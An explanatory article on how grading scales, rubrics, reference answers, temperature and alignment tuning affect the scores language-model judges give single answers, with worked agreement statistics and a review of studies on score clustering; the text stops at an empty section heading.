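# How scales, rubrics and reference answers change the scores language models give to single answers

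## How a language model grades a single answer

In LLM-as-a-judge, a large language model, called the judge, evaluates the output of another system, usually another language model. The practice spread because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics work badly on open-ended questions. Those metrics count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, but two good answers to an open-ended question may have little wording in common. Developers now use judges to run benchmarks and to replace human feedback during training. Some schools and education companies use them to mark essays.

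In the simplest arrangement, called pointwise scoring, single-answer grading or absolute scoring, the judge receives one answer and returns one number. That number depends on the answer, but also on the range of scores available, the wording of the criteria and the judge's tendency to favor some numbers over others. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a judge was used to score a financial advisory assistant, adding a single example of a 4-point answer to the prompt shifted the scores of unrelated answers.

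### The parts of a grading prompt

A grading prompt has a small number of standard parts. The invented prompt below contains all of them.

| Part | Text in the example |
|---|---|
| Task description | Grade the answer for correctness and completeness, using the rubric. |
| Question | Why does bread dough rise? |
| Answer to grade | Yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off gas, which makes the dough swell. |
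| Rubric | 5 = correct and complete; 4 = correct, with a minor gap; 3 = partly correct; 2 = mostly wrong; 1 = wrong or off the topic |
| Reference answer (optional) | Yeast ferments sugars and releases carbon dioxide. Gluten, a stretchy network of proteins, traps the gas, so the dough expands. |
| Output format | Write one sentence of feedback, then "Score:" and a whole number from 1 to 5. |

The rubric states the criteria in five entries, each describing one score level. The scale range, here 1 to 5, appears in both the rubric and the output format. An experimenter who wants to try a 1-to-10 scale therefore has to write five new level descriptions or drop the descriptions altogether, and either choice changes the rubric as well as the range.

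The reference answer is an example of a good answer for the judge to grade against. In the bread example, it makes it easy to spot that the graded answer never mentions gluten. Without the reference, the judge would have to rely on what it learned about gluten in training. The rubric does not make clear whether the omission is "a minor gap" (a 4) or leaves the answer only "partly correct" (a 3), and two careful human graders could disagree.

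Prompts vary widely in how fully they specify these parts. The template that Li, Dou and colleagues used describes every level from 1 to 5. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had judges score from 0 to 100 but described only five bands of about twenty points each, so nothing in the prompt distinguishes a 64 from a 71. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, used no quality scale. Their benchmark asks AI agents to write follow-ups to scientific papers, a task with no reference answer. The scientists who proposed each follow-up stated the conditions it must meet, the researchers turned those conditions into narrow questions, and the judge, GPT-6 Astra, answered them one by one. The score is the share of questions the submission passes.

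### From probabilities to a score

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a number. Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Once the judge has written its feedback on the bread answer and the word "Score:", nearly all of the probability falls on the digits 1 to 5. Suppose the judge puts 1% on 1, 4% on 2, 25% on 3, 55% on 4 and 15% on 5. These five probabilities are the score distribution for the answer.

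The software that runs the judge then picks a digit. It can take the most likely one, which gives 4 every time, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which gives 4 in 55% of runs and 3 in a quarter. With random draws, two runs of the same prompt match only 39% of the time, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. Some evaluators instead use the mean of the distribution, here 3.79, as a probability-weighted score.

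Temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely digit. At 0.7, the bread answer would get a 4 about 66% of the time, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely token. The feedback is another source of variation, because the probabilities for the digits depend on all the text before them. If the feedback mentions the missing gluten, the model may well give 3 a higher probability than it would otherwise.

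How much a judge's scores vary between runs differs considerably by judge and task. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran each judge three times on the same material and reports that Qwen 3, its most reliable judge on a set of open-ended chat questions, gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models from four providers mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam at a temperature of 0.7, then re-ran eleven of the models on a smaller set at 0. Sampling temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the run-to-run variance, depending on the judge. Only one judge became fully deterministic at 0, so a zero setting does not guarantee identical scores.

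Experiments on judges also use different temperature settings, which makes their figures for stability hard to compare. Li, Dou and colleagues set the temperature to 0 so that, as far as possible, scores would change only because of their changes to the prompt. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, left it at 1 and turned off the models' extended reasoning. Lee and colleagues averaged four runs of their judge on each rubric question to reduce the effect of randomness. Averaging makes a score steadier, but Sunkavalli found that it did not make the essay judges as accurate as a second trained human rater on most of the exams where he could make that comparison.

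### Three protocols from 2023

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). They built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. They also tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 as judges and set out three protocols for judging.

In single-answer grading, the judge model receives a question and one answer and assigns a score. The prompt in "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" lists six qualities to consider (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail). The judge writes a short explanation and then gives a rating from 1 to 10. The prompt doesn't describe what each score means, so the judge has no stated criteria for separating a 6 from a 7.

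In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same question and either picks the better one or marks a tie. Judges often favoured whichever answer came first, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

Reference-guided grading adds a reference solution to the prompt. It works with one answer or two, and the paper includes templates for both. The researchers introduced it because GPT-4 sometimes misgraded answers to math problems that it could solve on its own, apparently misled by the wrong answers it was grading. They had the judge first solve the problem separately, then put that solution in the grading prompt.

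Single-answer grading spread largely because it takes fewer calls to the judge than pairwise comparison. Evaluating six models takes six calls per question, while comparing every pair takes fifteen, or thirty if each pair is judged in both orders. For twenty models, single-answer grading takes 20 calls and pairwise comparison takes 190, or 380 in both orders. Adding a twenty-first model then requires one more call per question, compared with twenty more pairwise comparisons. Pairwise comparison also needs a rival answer, which a company monitoring its own assistant may not have. Li, Dou and colleagues make this point about industrial use, and add that absolute scores are better suited to standardised, quantitative analysis.

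Zheng and colleagues chose single-answer grading to score a longer list of models, citing its "scalability and simplicity", after finding that its verdicts matched pairwise ones well. GPT-4 gave the answer in each of the 160 turns a score out of 10, and the average became the model's MT-Bench score. GPT-4 itself scored 8.99, the best version of Vicuna-13B (an open chat model of the time) scored 6.39, and LLaMA-13B, the base model for Vicuna, scored 2.61. They also cautioned that a judge that sees one answer at a time may miss small differences between answers, and that absolute scores are likely to change more than pairwise verdicts when someone replaces the judge model.

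### Measuring agreement

Researchers judge the quality of a language model's scores by comparing them with human scores for the same answers. They check stability by comparing the scores with those the same model gives under another prompt or on another run. The measures used for these comparisons can disagree sharply. For example, if human graders give five answers the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the model gives them 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, the model has ranked the answers correctly but has scored the weak ones too high and placed all five in the top half of the scale.

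| Measure | What it captures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | How closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line | 1.0 |
| Spearman correlation | The same, computed on ranks instead of scores | 1.0 |
| Mean absolute deviation | The average gap between the two scores for an answer, ignoring its direction | 1.0 point |
| Flip rate | The share of answers whose score changes when the prompt changes | 80%, if both sets came from one judge under two prompts |
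| Repeat agreement | The share of answers that get the same score when the same prompt runs again | Needs a second run |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC), absolute agreement, single rater | The share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers | 0.625 |

The last value takes some working out. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each score as a sum: an overall mean, plus an amount for how good the item is, plus an amount for how lenient or harsh the rater is, plus a remainder. The absolute-agreement ICC is the variance of the item part divided by the variance of all three varying parts together. With *V* for each variance, that is

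$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{V_{\text{item}}}{V_{\text{item}}+V_{\text{rater}}+V_{\text{rest}}}$$

With *n* answers and *k* raters, the estimates of the three variances are

$$V_{\text{item}}=\frac{MS_I-MS_E}{k},\qquad V_{\text{rater}}=\frac{MS_R-MS_E}{n},\qquad V_{\text{rest}}=MS_E$$

where each *MS* is a mean square, that is, a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom. The subscripts stand for items, raters and error (the remainder). Here *n* is 5 and *k* is 2, with the human scores as one rater and the judge as the other.

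The grand mean of all ten scores is 3.5. The five answers have average scores of 2, 2.75, 3.5, 4.25 and 5, and their squared distances from 3.5 add up to 5.625. Multiplying by two raters gives 11.25, and dividing by four degrees of freedom gives an *MS_I* of 2.8125. The raters' own averages are 3 and 4, each half a point from the grand mean, so *MS_R* is 5 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 2.5, with one degree of freedom. The squared distances of all ten scores from the grand mean total 15. Taking away 11.25 and 2.5 leaves 1.25, which over four degrees of freedom gives an *MS_E* of 0.3125. The variances are therefore 2.5/2 = 1.25 for the items, 2.1875/5 = 0.4375 for the raters and 0.3125 for the remainder, and the ICC is

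$$\frac{1.25}{1.25+0.4375+0.3125}=\frac{1.25}{2}=0.625$$

Two differences lower the judge's agreement with the human scores. Its average is one point too high, which raises *MS_R*, and its scores cover half the range of the human scores. Since the example contains no random noise, the narrower range accounts for all of *MS_E*. The consistency version of the ICC leaves out the rater term and equals 1.25/1.5625, or 0.8. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both versions when raters differ systematically, because a consistency value well above the absolute-agreement value is a sign of such a difference.

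Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, suggest reading ICC values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent. They intend these bands for studies with at least 30 varied items and three raters, so the five answers in the example are too few to justify calling its 0.625 "moderate". They also warn that the ICC falls when the items differ little. A judge that grades only strong answers can therefore get a low value even if its errors are small.

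The pattern in the example is common in real data. The twelve essay judges that Sunkavalli tested had similar Pearson correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Yet on a scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. The human scores came from online correction platforms and are imperfect, which probably lowers all the correlations, but the 219-point gap between the two judges does not depend on them. The gap may not matter much for ranking essays, but it matters a great deal when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 points, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite.

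Repeat agreement alone is poor evidence of accuracy, because a judge can repeat the same mistake. Tiwari had two small open models score 300 answers three times each and counted an answer as consistent only if all three scores were identical. Llama-3-8B was consistent on 97.3% of the answers and Qwen2.5-7B on 92.3%, but their Pearson correlations with the human scores were only 0.275 and 0.340. Both are weak judges by current standards, and an even weaker model wrote the answers, so we can infer little about frontier systems from these correlations.

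Whether a change of scale appears to affect scores also depends on the measure used to compare them. Suppose a judge gives five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a 0-to-5 scale, and then 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 on a 0-to-10 scale. Halving the second set to put both on a 0-to-5 scale gives 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, the same numbers as in the worked example. A researcher would conclude from the Pearson correlation of 1.0 that the scale made no difference, but from the ICC of 0.625 that it made a large one. Li, Zhao and colleagues chose the ICC for their comparison of scales because, they argue, Pearson correlation reflects relative ranking and misses shifts in calibration.

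## Four views of what the score is worth

Researchers disagree about whether to make a judge's scores more reliable by improving the prompt, changing how software reads the judge's output, or asking the judge a different question. Their papers contain four broad views of what a single score is worth, and several contain more than one.

In an invented case, a judge gives a 4 to the bread answer from the earlier example, here called answer A. Answer B makes the same points, but it also names the gas as carbon dioxide and opens with "There is no doubt about this." Graded alone, B also gets a 4. When the judge compares the two answers, it picks B in either order. Each view explains differently why the judge picks B but gives both answers the same score.

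### A complete prompt makes the score a measurement

The most optimistic view is that a score is a usable measurement once the prompt fixes the scale, the criteria and an example of a good answer. This view begins with MT-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues inferred that GPT-4 had a "relatively stable internal rubric" because its single-answer grades agreed well with its pairwise verdicts and with human preferences. However, they converted the scores into pairwise verdicts before measuring agreement, so a judge that scored every answer one point too high would have agreed just as well. The result supports a stable ranking under one prompt, but it leaves open whether an answer that scores 7 under that prompt would also score 7 under another.

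In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained an open model to grade against whatever rubric the user supplies, rather than by the judge's internal standards. The rubric describes every level from 1 to 5, and the model also receives a reference answer that would earn a 5. Their best argument is that a reference lets the judge base the score on what the answer and the reference have in common, so it doesn't have to solve the task before grading. They concede that grading an answer alone is harder than ranking, but they consider it more practical.

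Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) set stricter conditions in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. They argue that putting a rubric in a prompt and asking for a number is not enough, because the judge may interpret the same rubric differently from one prompt to the next, give reasons that nobody can check, and set the boundaries between levels differently from human graders. Their system, RULERS, uses a language model to convert the rubric into a checklist once, then applies the same checklist to every answer. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence, which the software checks against the answer where it can. A statistical model fitted to human-scored examples then converts the results into a score.

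On this view, the rubric is at fault in the bread case because it doesn't make clear whether naming the gas matters. If it does matter, a checklist item for the gas would put B ahead. Otherwise, both answers deserve a 4, and the comparison applied an unstated criterion. More generally, if this view is right, fuller prompts should bring scores closer to human ones, and rewording a rubric without changing its meaning should not change the scores. This approach requires more human work, since the last step of RULERS needs human scores for the specific task.

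### The printed number loses part of the judgment

Other researchers think the printed number is a poor summary of what the judge computed. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) report in *G-EVAL* that one digit usually dominates on some tasks, such as 3 on a 1-to-5 scale, so the scores hardly vary. Judges also tend to print whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, which produces ties between answers of different quality. The paper addresses both problems with the probability-weighted score.

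Suppose that answer A has the score distribution given earlier, with 55% on 4 and a mean of 3.79. For answer B, the judge puts 1% on 1, 2% on 2, 7% on 3, 55% on 4 and 35% on 5. The most likely digit is again 4, but the mean is 4.21. The judge did rate B higher, and the scores didn't match the comparison only because the software kept the most likely digit and discarded the rest of the distribution.

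Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, base their argument on mismatches like this one. They count a pair of answers as inconsistent when the scores and the comparison disagree, including when the scores tie but the comparison has a winner. Under that definition, a coarse scale produces many inconsistencies because it produces many ties. They therefore have the judge score on a finer scale, such as 100 points, then take the mean of the distribution and convert it back to the original range.

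They also prove that two different distributions can share a printed score and still have different means. This is a modest result, since the mean loses information too, including how spread out the probability is. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 has a mean of 3, and so does one that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5.

Taking the mean also assumes that the probabilities reflect the answer. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) suspect that the probabilities partly reflect the judge's tendency to produce certain numbers. To measure this tendency, they ask the judge for a random whole number within the scale range. A judge without the tendency would make every number equally likely, so any departure shows which numbers it tends to produce. When the judge later grades an answer, they lower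 the probabilities of those numbers and raise the others.

This correction can change a verdict. If the judge in the bread case were three times as likely to produce a 4 as any other digit, a full correction would divide answer A's 55% probability of a 4 by three, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 100%. The most likely digit would then be 3, and the mean would fall from 3.79 to 3.67. The method depends on the judge favoring the same digits when it grades as when it picks random numbers, which did not hold on every task that Asato and colleagues tried.

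If this view is right, mean scores should track human scores better than the most likely digits do, and correction should help most where a judge's habits are strongest. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) directly compares means with the most likely digits. Means are harder to calculate when providers don't reveal token probabilities. Liu and colleagues had to estimate GPT-4's probabilities by running each prompt many times.

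### Comparison asks an easier question

Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, observe that people often find it easier to say which of two options is better than to score each one. Examiners have long ranked candidates this way, and Liusie and colleagues trace the idea to Thurstone in 1927. The argument for using comparison with language models is that pointwise scoring requires a judge to assess how good an answer is and then decide which number matches that quality. Comparison removes the second step, so a judge can tell that B is better than A without a stable idea of what a 7 means. Liusie and colleagues add that scores often have only relative meaning, and they test their judges only on rankings.

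On this view, the comparison in the bread case was right. Naming carbon dioxide improves B too little to move it up a whole level, but the improvement is easy to see next to A. If this view is right, comparisons should match human rankings better than scores do, especially for small models. Liusie and colleagues worked with open models of the time, such as FlanT5 and Llama 2, and suspected that only much larger models could rate answers well on a scale. Comparisons should also change less than scores when the judge model is replaced, as Zheng and colleagues expected.

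Comparing answers with each other cannot show how good each one is in absolute terms. Liusie and colleagues rank answers by the share of comparisons each one wins, which depends on the other answers in the set. The best of five failing essays wins all its comparisons, so this share is useless for setting a pass mark.

The verdicts also have faults. Answer order affects them, and Liusie and colleagues propose an adjustment for this. Wang and colleagues point out that verdicts can also be circular. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking of the three answers fits all of its verdicts.

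### Comparison magnifies irrelevant differences

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, draw the opposite lesson from human behavior. In their example, an interviewer choosing between Alice and Bob for a research engineering job may pick Alice because she speaks more fluently, even if Bob has stronger technical skills. They argue that seeing two answers side by side likewise draws a judge towards superficial features, whereas a judge that sees one answer can concentrate on whether it does what was asked.

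Their most telling evidence comes from comparisons that the judge got wrong. When they asked the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, it often described the weaker answer's flaw correctly and chose that answer anyway. Missing the flaw can't explain those errors, so the judge seems to have given it too little weight.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, call the problem distracted evaluation and define it precisely. Let *x* be the question, *y* an answer and *p* the criterion that the judge has to apply. Let *y_f* be the same answer with an added feature *f*, such as an assertive tone, extra words or flattery, that makes no difference to its quality under *p*. If *R* is the judge's evaluation, the judge is distracted when

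$$R(y\mid x,p)\neq R(y_f\mid x,p)\quad\text{although}\quad p(y)=p(y_f)$$

The definition covers both protocols, but comparison looks more vulnerable to irrelevant features. When two answers are equally good on the criterion, only the irrelevant feature distinguishes them. A judge can declare a tie, though Tripathi and colleagues found that their judges seldom did. In pointwise scoring, the judge can give both answers the same score.

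Perhaps B won because of its confident opening sentence. An experimenter could test this by deleting the sentence and running the comparison again. If the judge still picked B, the carbon dioxide would be the more likely reason. The view predicts that, across many such tests, adding a stylistic feature to the weaker answer will reverse comparisons more often than it reverses the order of the scores. That would matter most where developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, because the model could learn to sound certain instead of being right.

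However, a scale too coarse to register a confident tone may also be too coarse to register a small factual improvement. Resistance to distraction favors pointwise scoring only if the scores still respond to real differences of a similar size. Jeong and colleagues also accept that comparison does better when neither answer was written to mislead, and Tripathi and colleagues accept that absolute scores lack context and can be poorly calibrated.

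### How far the views combine

Some of the methods already draw on more than one view. Tripathi and colleagues defend pointwise scoring, but with probability-weighted scores. In Jeong and colleagues' PREPAIR procedure, the judge first writes an assessment of each answer alone, then compares the answers with both assessments in the prompt. Wang and colleagues repair both pointwise scoring and comparison. For comparisons, one of their methods adds up each verdict's probabilities across the two answer orders and picks the verdict with the highest total. RULERS uses a detailed rubric and also corrects the judge's raw numbers, although it corrects them against human scores and not against the judge's habits.

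Combining methods does not show which result to trust when they disagree, and the methods can also agree on a wrong result. In the bread case, the mean and the comparison both put B ahead. But a confident tone could have raised the probability of a 5 when the judge saw B alone. If so, both results contain the same error.

### The disputed points

The first dispute is over what causes scores to cluster. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, attribute it to alignment, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. If they are right, any assistant used as a judge will have the problem, and a better rubric can only reduce it. If the main cause is vague level descriptions, a better rubric should largely remove it. Human scores can be uneven too, and Sato and colleagues warn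 that a judge's scores can correlate highly with them because its habits happen to match the human distribution. The judge can then do worse on material where they don't match.

Researchers also disagree about whether one scale range is best. Wang and colleagues favor finer scales because they preserve more of the judge's distinctions. Kim and colleagues use five levels and describe each one. Describing every level of a fine scale is hard, because nobody can write a hundred descriptions that a judge, or a person, could reliably tell apart. Sato and colleagues would treat the range as a setting to tune, which implies the best choice may change with the model and the task.

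A more basic question is whether judges follow a rubric's meaning. Li, Dou and colleagues found that changing the order of the level descriptions or the level labels shifted scores somewhat, although neither change affects the rubric's meaning. Experimenters can also change the meaning and check whether the scores follow. Both tests are necessary because a judge that ignored the rubric altogether would also give stable scores when the meaning stayed the same.

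Researchers disagree about reference answers for a related reason. Kim and colleagues argue that a reference supplies knowledge the judge may lack. Li, Dou and colleagues report that the score attached to a reference substantially affects the judge's score distribution, which suggests that the judge also uses the reference as a numerical anchor. Changing a reference's score while keeping its text fixed separates the two effects.

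Which protocol errs less depends largely on which errors an experimenter counts. A test of ordinary answers rewards agreement with human preferences, and Jeong and colleagues themselves report that comparison does better at this. If the answers are polished but wrong, the test instead rewards resistance to style. Even flawless comparisons only rank answers, so on their own they can't show whether an answer is good enough. Including an answer of known quality would give the ranking a fixed point, but someone would first have to establish how good that answer is.

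## Why scores pile up on a few numbers

Some of the earliest work on language models as judges found that scores cluster on a few numbers. Liu and colleagues (2023) saw one digit dominate the scores on a 1-to-5 scale. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) asked GPT-4 to score about 106,000 translated segments from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"). With a human translation in the prompt as a reference, GPT-4 gave 53.3% of the segments a 95, 21.3% a 90 and 8.6% a 100, so three of the 101 possible scores accounted for 83% of the total. (The paper's text lists the three most common scores as 80, 95 and 100, but its table shows 90, 95 and 100.) Nearly all the scores were multiples of five, and fewer than 1% were below 60.

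Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, also found that scores cluster when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate summaries from SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries scored by human experts. Across 64,000 scores on a 1-to-100 scale, the models gave 90 and 95 especially often, with peaks at other round numbers such as 70, 75 and 80. Scores such as 92 were far rarer, and there were almost none from 1 to 60. Stureborg and colleagues note that people also favor round numbers and that academic grading often makes little use of scores below 60. The models may have learned both habits from human writing, though the paper doesn't test this.

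Scores can also cluster within a single reply. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each summary's coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance in one reply. GPT-4's scores for coherence and consistency had a Pearson correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human scores. Each score depends on the text before it, so the later scores end up closer to the first. In a similar test with GPT-3.5, the coherence scores agreed best with the experts' when coherence came first in the reply.

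### What the ties cost

Suppose a judge gives 20% of answers a 7, 60% an 8 and 20% a 9, regardless of their quality. The probability that two answers tie is

$$0.2^2+0.6^2+0.2^2=0.44$$

The judge gives both answers the same score in 44% of pairs. When the scores differ, the better answer gets the higher one only half the time, or in 28% of all pairs.

Such a judge can still look accurate. If human graders give 7s, 8s and 9s in the same proportions but the two sets of scores are unrelated, the judge's scores will match theirs exactly on 44% of answers and fall within one point on 92%. The correlation would be zero, but an evaluator who reports only the share of scores within one point would miss the problem.

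Real judges' scores carry information, but ties are common. In the distribution of GPT-4 scores that Kocmi and Federmann report, two translations picked at random would tie 34% of the time, or 41% when the prompt has no reference. If GPT-4 had used all 101 numbers equally often, they would tie about 1% of the time.

The ties did little harm when Kocmi and Federmann averaged the scores to rank whole translation systems. GPT-4 put 89.8% of pairs of systems in the same order as the human ratings did, compared with 85.0% for the best earlier metric. An average can separate two systems even if the judge uses only two numbers. A system that gets a 95 on 60% of its segments and a 90 on the rest averages 93, while one that gets each score half the time averages 92.5. With 2,000 segments per system, chance variation in the difference between the averages is only about 0.08 points, so a gap of half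 a point is easy to detect.

GPT-4 did less well on individual segments. Kocmi and Federmann measured this with Kendall correlation, which compares how two sets of scores order each pair of items. GPT-4's correlations were 0.36 to 0.38 across the three language pairs, and those of the best earlier metric were 0.36 to 0.43. Kocmi and Federmann suspect that ties account for some of the shortfall. Ties can also raise the correlation. Liu and colleagues got a higher Kendall correlation from whole-number scores than from finer ones, but they warn that the comparison is unfair because the whole-number scores contain so many ties.

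Clustering therefore matters less for a leaderboard than for anyone relying on the score of one answer, for example to apply a pass mark or choose the better of two drafts.

### Similar answers or a habit of the judge

Scores may also cluster because the answers are about equally good. Kocmi and Federmann raise this possibility because the translations they scored came from strong systems. The SummEval experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, so a judge that also gave mostly 4s and 5s would be right.

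Similar quality could explain why most of the translation scores lie between 90 and 100, but not why more than half are exactly 95 and none are 94, 96 or 97. The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. When Kocmi and Federmann scored the same translations with a second wording of the 0-to-100 prompt, the share of 95s fell from 53.3% to 44.6% with a reference and from 60.6% to 49.4% without one.

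An experimenter can separate the two explanations by choosing answers so that every human score occurs equally often. If the judge still gives most of them the same few scores, similar quality can't be the reason. Without a balanced set, a weaker test is to compare several sets of answers whose human scores are distributed differently. If the judge's scores reflect quality, their distribution should also change from set to set.

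Both tests depend on the human scores being accurate. If those scores contain errors, some answers with the lowest or highest human score deserve a score closer to the middle. Even a perfect judge would then seem to avoid the ends of the scale.

### Models before and after tuning

In January 2026, Sato and colleagues compared models before and after alignment to test whether it causes scores to cluster. Alignment here means instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses, and preference tuning, which trains it towards responses that people prefer. They used Gemma, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen 2, four families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. All date from 2023 or 2024, and their developers had released both untuned and tuned versions of each.

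The models scored translations in seven language pairs, grammar corrections in English and Japanese, and the difficulty of words in nine languages. The scale ran from 0 to 9. Each model scored every item ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and the researchers used the average as the final score.

After tuning, the translation scores clustered heavily around 8 for most language pairs. Their distributions had similar shapes across language pairs, although the human scores for those pairs were distributed quite differently. So by the weaker test, the clustering came at least partly from the judges.

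To measure the clustering, Sato and colleagues used kurtosis, which describes how sharply a distribution peaks and how far its rare values lie from the center. For *n* scores with mean *x̄* and standard deviation *s*, it is

$$\mathrm{kurtosis}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{s}\right)^4-3$$

Subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of a normal distribution (the bell curve) zero. Because each score's distance from the mean is raised to the fourth power, a few distant scores make kurtosis very large when nearly all the others are the same. The invented distributions below show how kurtosis compares with the chance of a tie.

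| Scores the judge gives | Chance that two answers tie | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Every score from 0 to 9 equally often | 10% | −1.2 |
| 7, 8 and 9 in 20%, 60% and 20% of cases | 44% | −0.5 |
| 7 and 8 equally often | 50% | −2.0 |
| 7, 8 and 9 in 5%, 90% and 5% of cases | 81.5% | 7.0 |
| 8 for 992 answers out of 1,000 and 2 for the other eight | 98.4% | 120 |

Very high kurtosis is good evidence that one score dominates, but low kurtosis doesn't rule out clustering. A judge that gives half the answers a 7 and the other half an 8 has the lowest possible kurtosis, even though half of all pairs of answers tie.

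The effects of tuning differed greatly between languages. The next table gives the results for English-to-German and Nepali-to-English translation. The value before tuning is on the left of each arrow, and accuracy is the Pearson correlation with human scores.

| Judge | English–German kurtosis | English–German accuracy | Nepali–English kurtosis | Nepali–English accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.27 → 128.17 | 0.33 → 0.08 | −0.34 → 0.45 | 0.21 → 0.37 |
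| Mistral 7B | 0.41 → 52.92 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.58 → −0.19 | 0.17 → 0.40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.53 → 21.05 | 0.33 → 0.35 | −0.64 → −0.95 | 0.32 → 0.45 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.53 → 21.05 or 4.21 | 0.33 → 0.38 | −0.39 → −0.77 | 0.44 → 0.52 |

The paper gives 21.05 for the tuned Qwen model on English–German in its main table but 4.21 in two later tables. The higher value is probably a copying error, because it matches the value for Llama in the row above.

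Tuning raised the kurtosis of the translation scores in only 15 of the 28 combinations of model and language pair. It did so for Gemma in all seven pairs, Mistral in five, Llama in two and Qwen in one. Kurtosis rose more consistently on the other tasks, in all 12 combinations for grammar correction and in 30 of 36 for word difficulty.

Sato and colleagues suggest that translations from Nepali and Sinhala show little clustering because tuning data contains less of those languages. The word-difficulty results don't fit this explanation well. For Sinhala words, kurtosis rose in all four models, and Llama's reached 18.41, the highest value in that task. For English words, it fell in three of the four. The Sinhala scores barely correlated with human scores, though, so the models may have given a default number to words they couldn't assess.

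The untuned models are also a difficult baseline. Many of them followed instructions poorly, and Sato and colleagues accept that randomness may partly explain the spread in these models' scores. Averaging ten runs makes the problem worse, because even random digits from 0 to 9 would produce averages close to a bell curve, with a kurtosis of about −0.1. In 24 of the 28 translation results, the untuned model's kurtosis was between −1 and 1, so a low value may reflect noise instead of careful use of the scale.

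Tuning made the judges more accurate in 24 of the 28 translation results, despite the clustering. The four exceptions were all Gemma's, in the language pairs where its kurtosis was highest. Its accuracy improved in the other three pairs, where its kurtosis stayed below 3. This suggests that severe clustering can cancel the benefit of following instructions better.

Across the tuned models, kurtosis and accuracy had a correlation of −0.60 on both the translation and grammar tasks. Using the higher value for Qwen would make the translation correlation −0.61. Leaving out Gemma's extreme result on English–German still gives −0.58, so that one point doesn't explain the relationship.

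The correlation doesn't show that clustering reduces accuracy. The human scores for English–German were also the most sharply peaked of the seven pairs. When human scores vary little, it is harder for any judge's scores to correlate with them, so the choice of language pair could produce both the high kurtosis and the low accuracy. The models also differ in ability, and a weak judge that can't tell good translations from bad may give most of them the same safe score, so poor accuracy could cause the clustering.

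An earlier version of the work, the Japanese conference paper *アライメントが大規模言語モデルの数値バイアスに与える影響* (佐藤, 金 and colleagues, 2025), partly addresses this problem by comparing the change in kurtosis with the change in accuracy for three of the model families. This removes any difference between language pairs that tuning leaves unchanged. The correlation was −0.68, so the models whose clustering increased most tended to gain least from tuning. Both papers report the same kurtosis values for these models, so the earlier one is not independent confirmation.

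These experiments make it likely that tuning increases clustering in some small models, but they can't show which part of the tuning is responsible, because the developers don't disclose all of their methods and data. The amount of clustering can still change after tuning, as Sato and colleagues found when they altered the scale range or the temperature.

The answers themselves also made a small difference. On English–German, three of the four tuned models were slightly more likely to repeat their most common score when the sentences had low perplexity, meaning that the text is easy for a language model to predict. Stureborg and colleagues found a related pattern in summaries rated for coherence: those GPT-4 rated 5 had an average perplexity of 5.34, and those it rated 2 averaged 8.15. The experts' ratings showed a much smaller difference, from 6.36 to 6.80. If judges give higher scores to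 text that reads smoothly, and most modern systems write smoothly, many answers would get the same high score for that reason alone. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

### The ends of the scale

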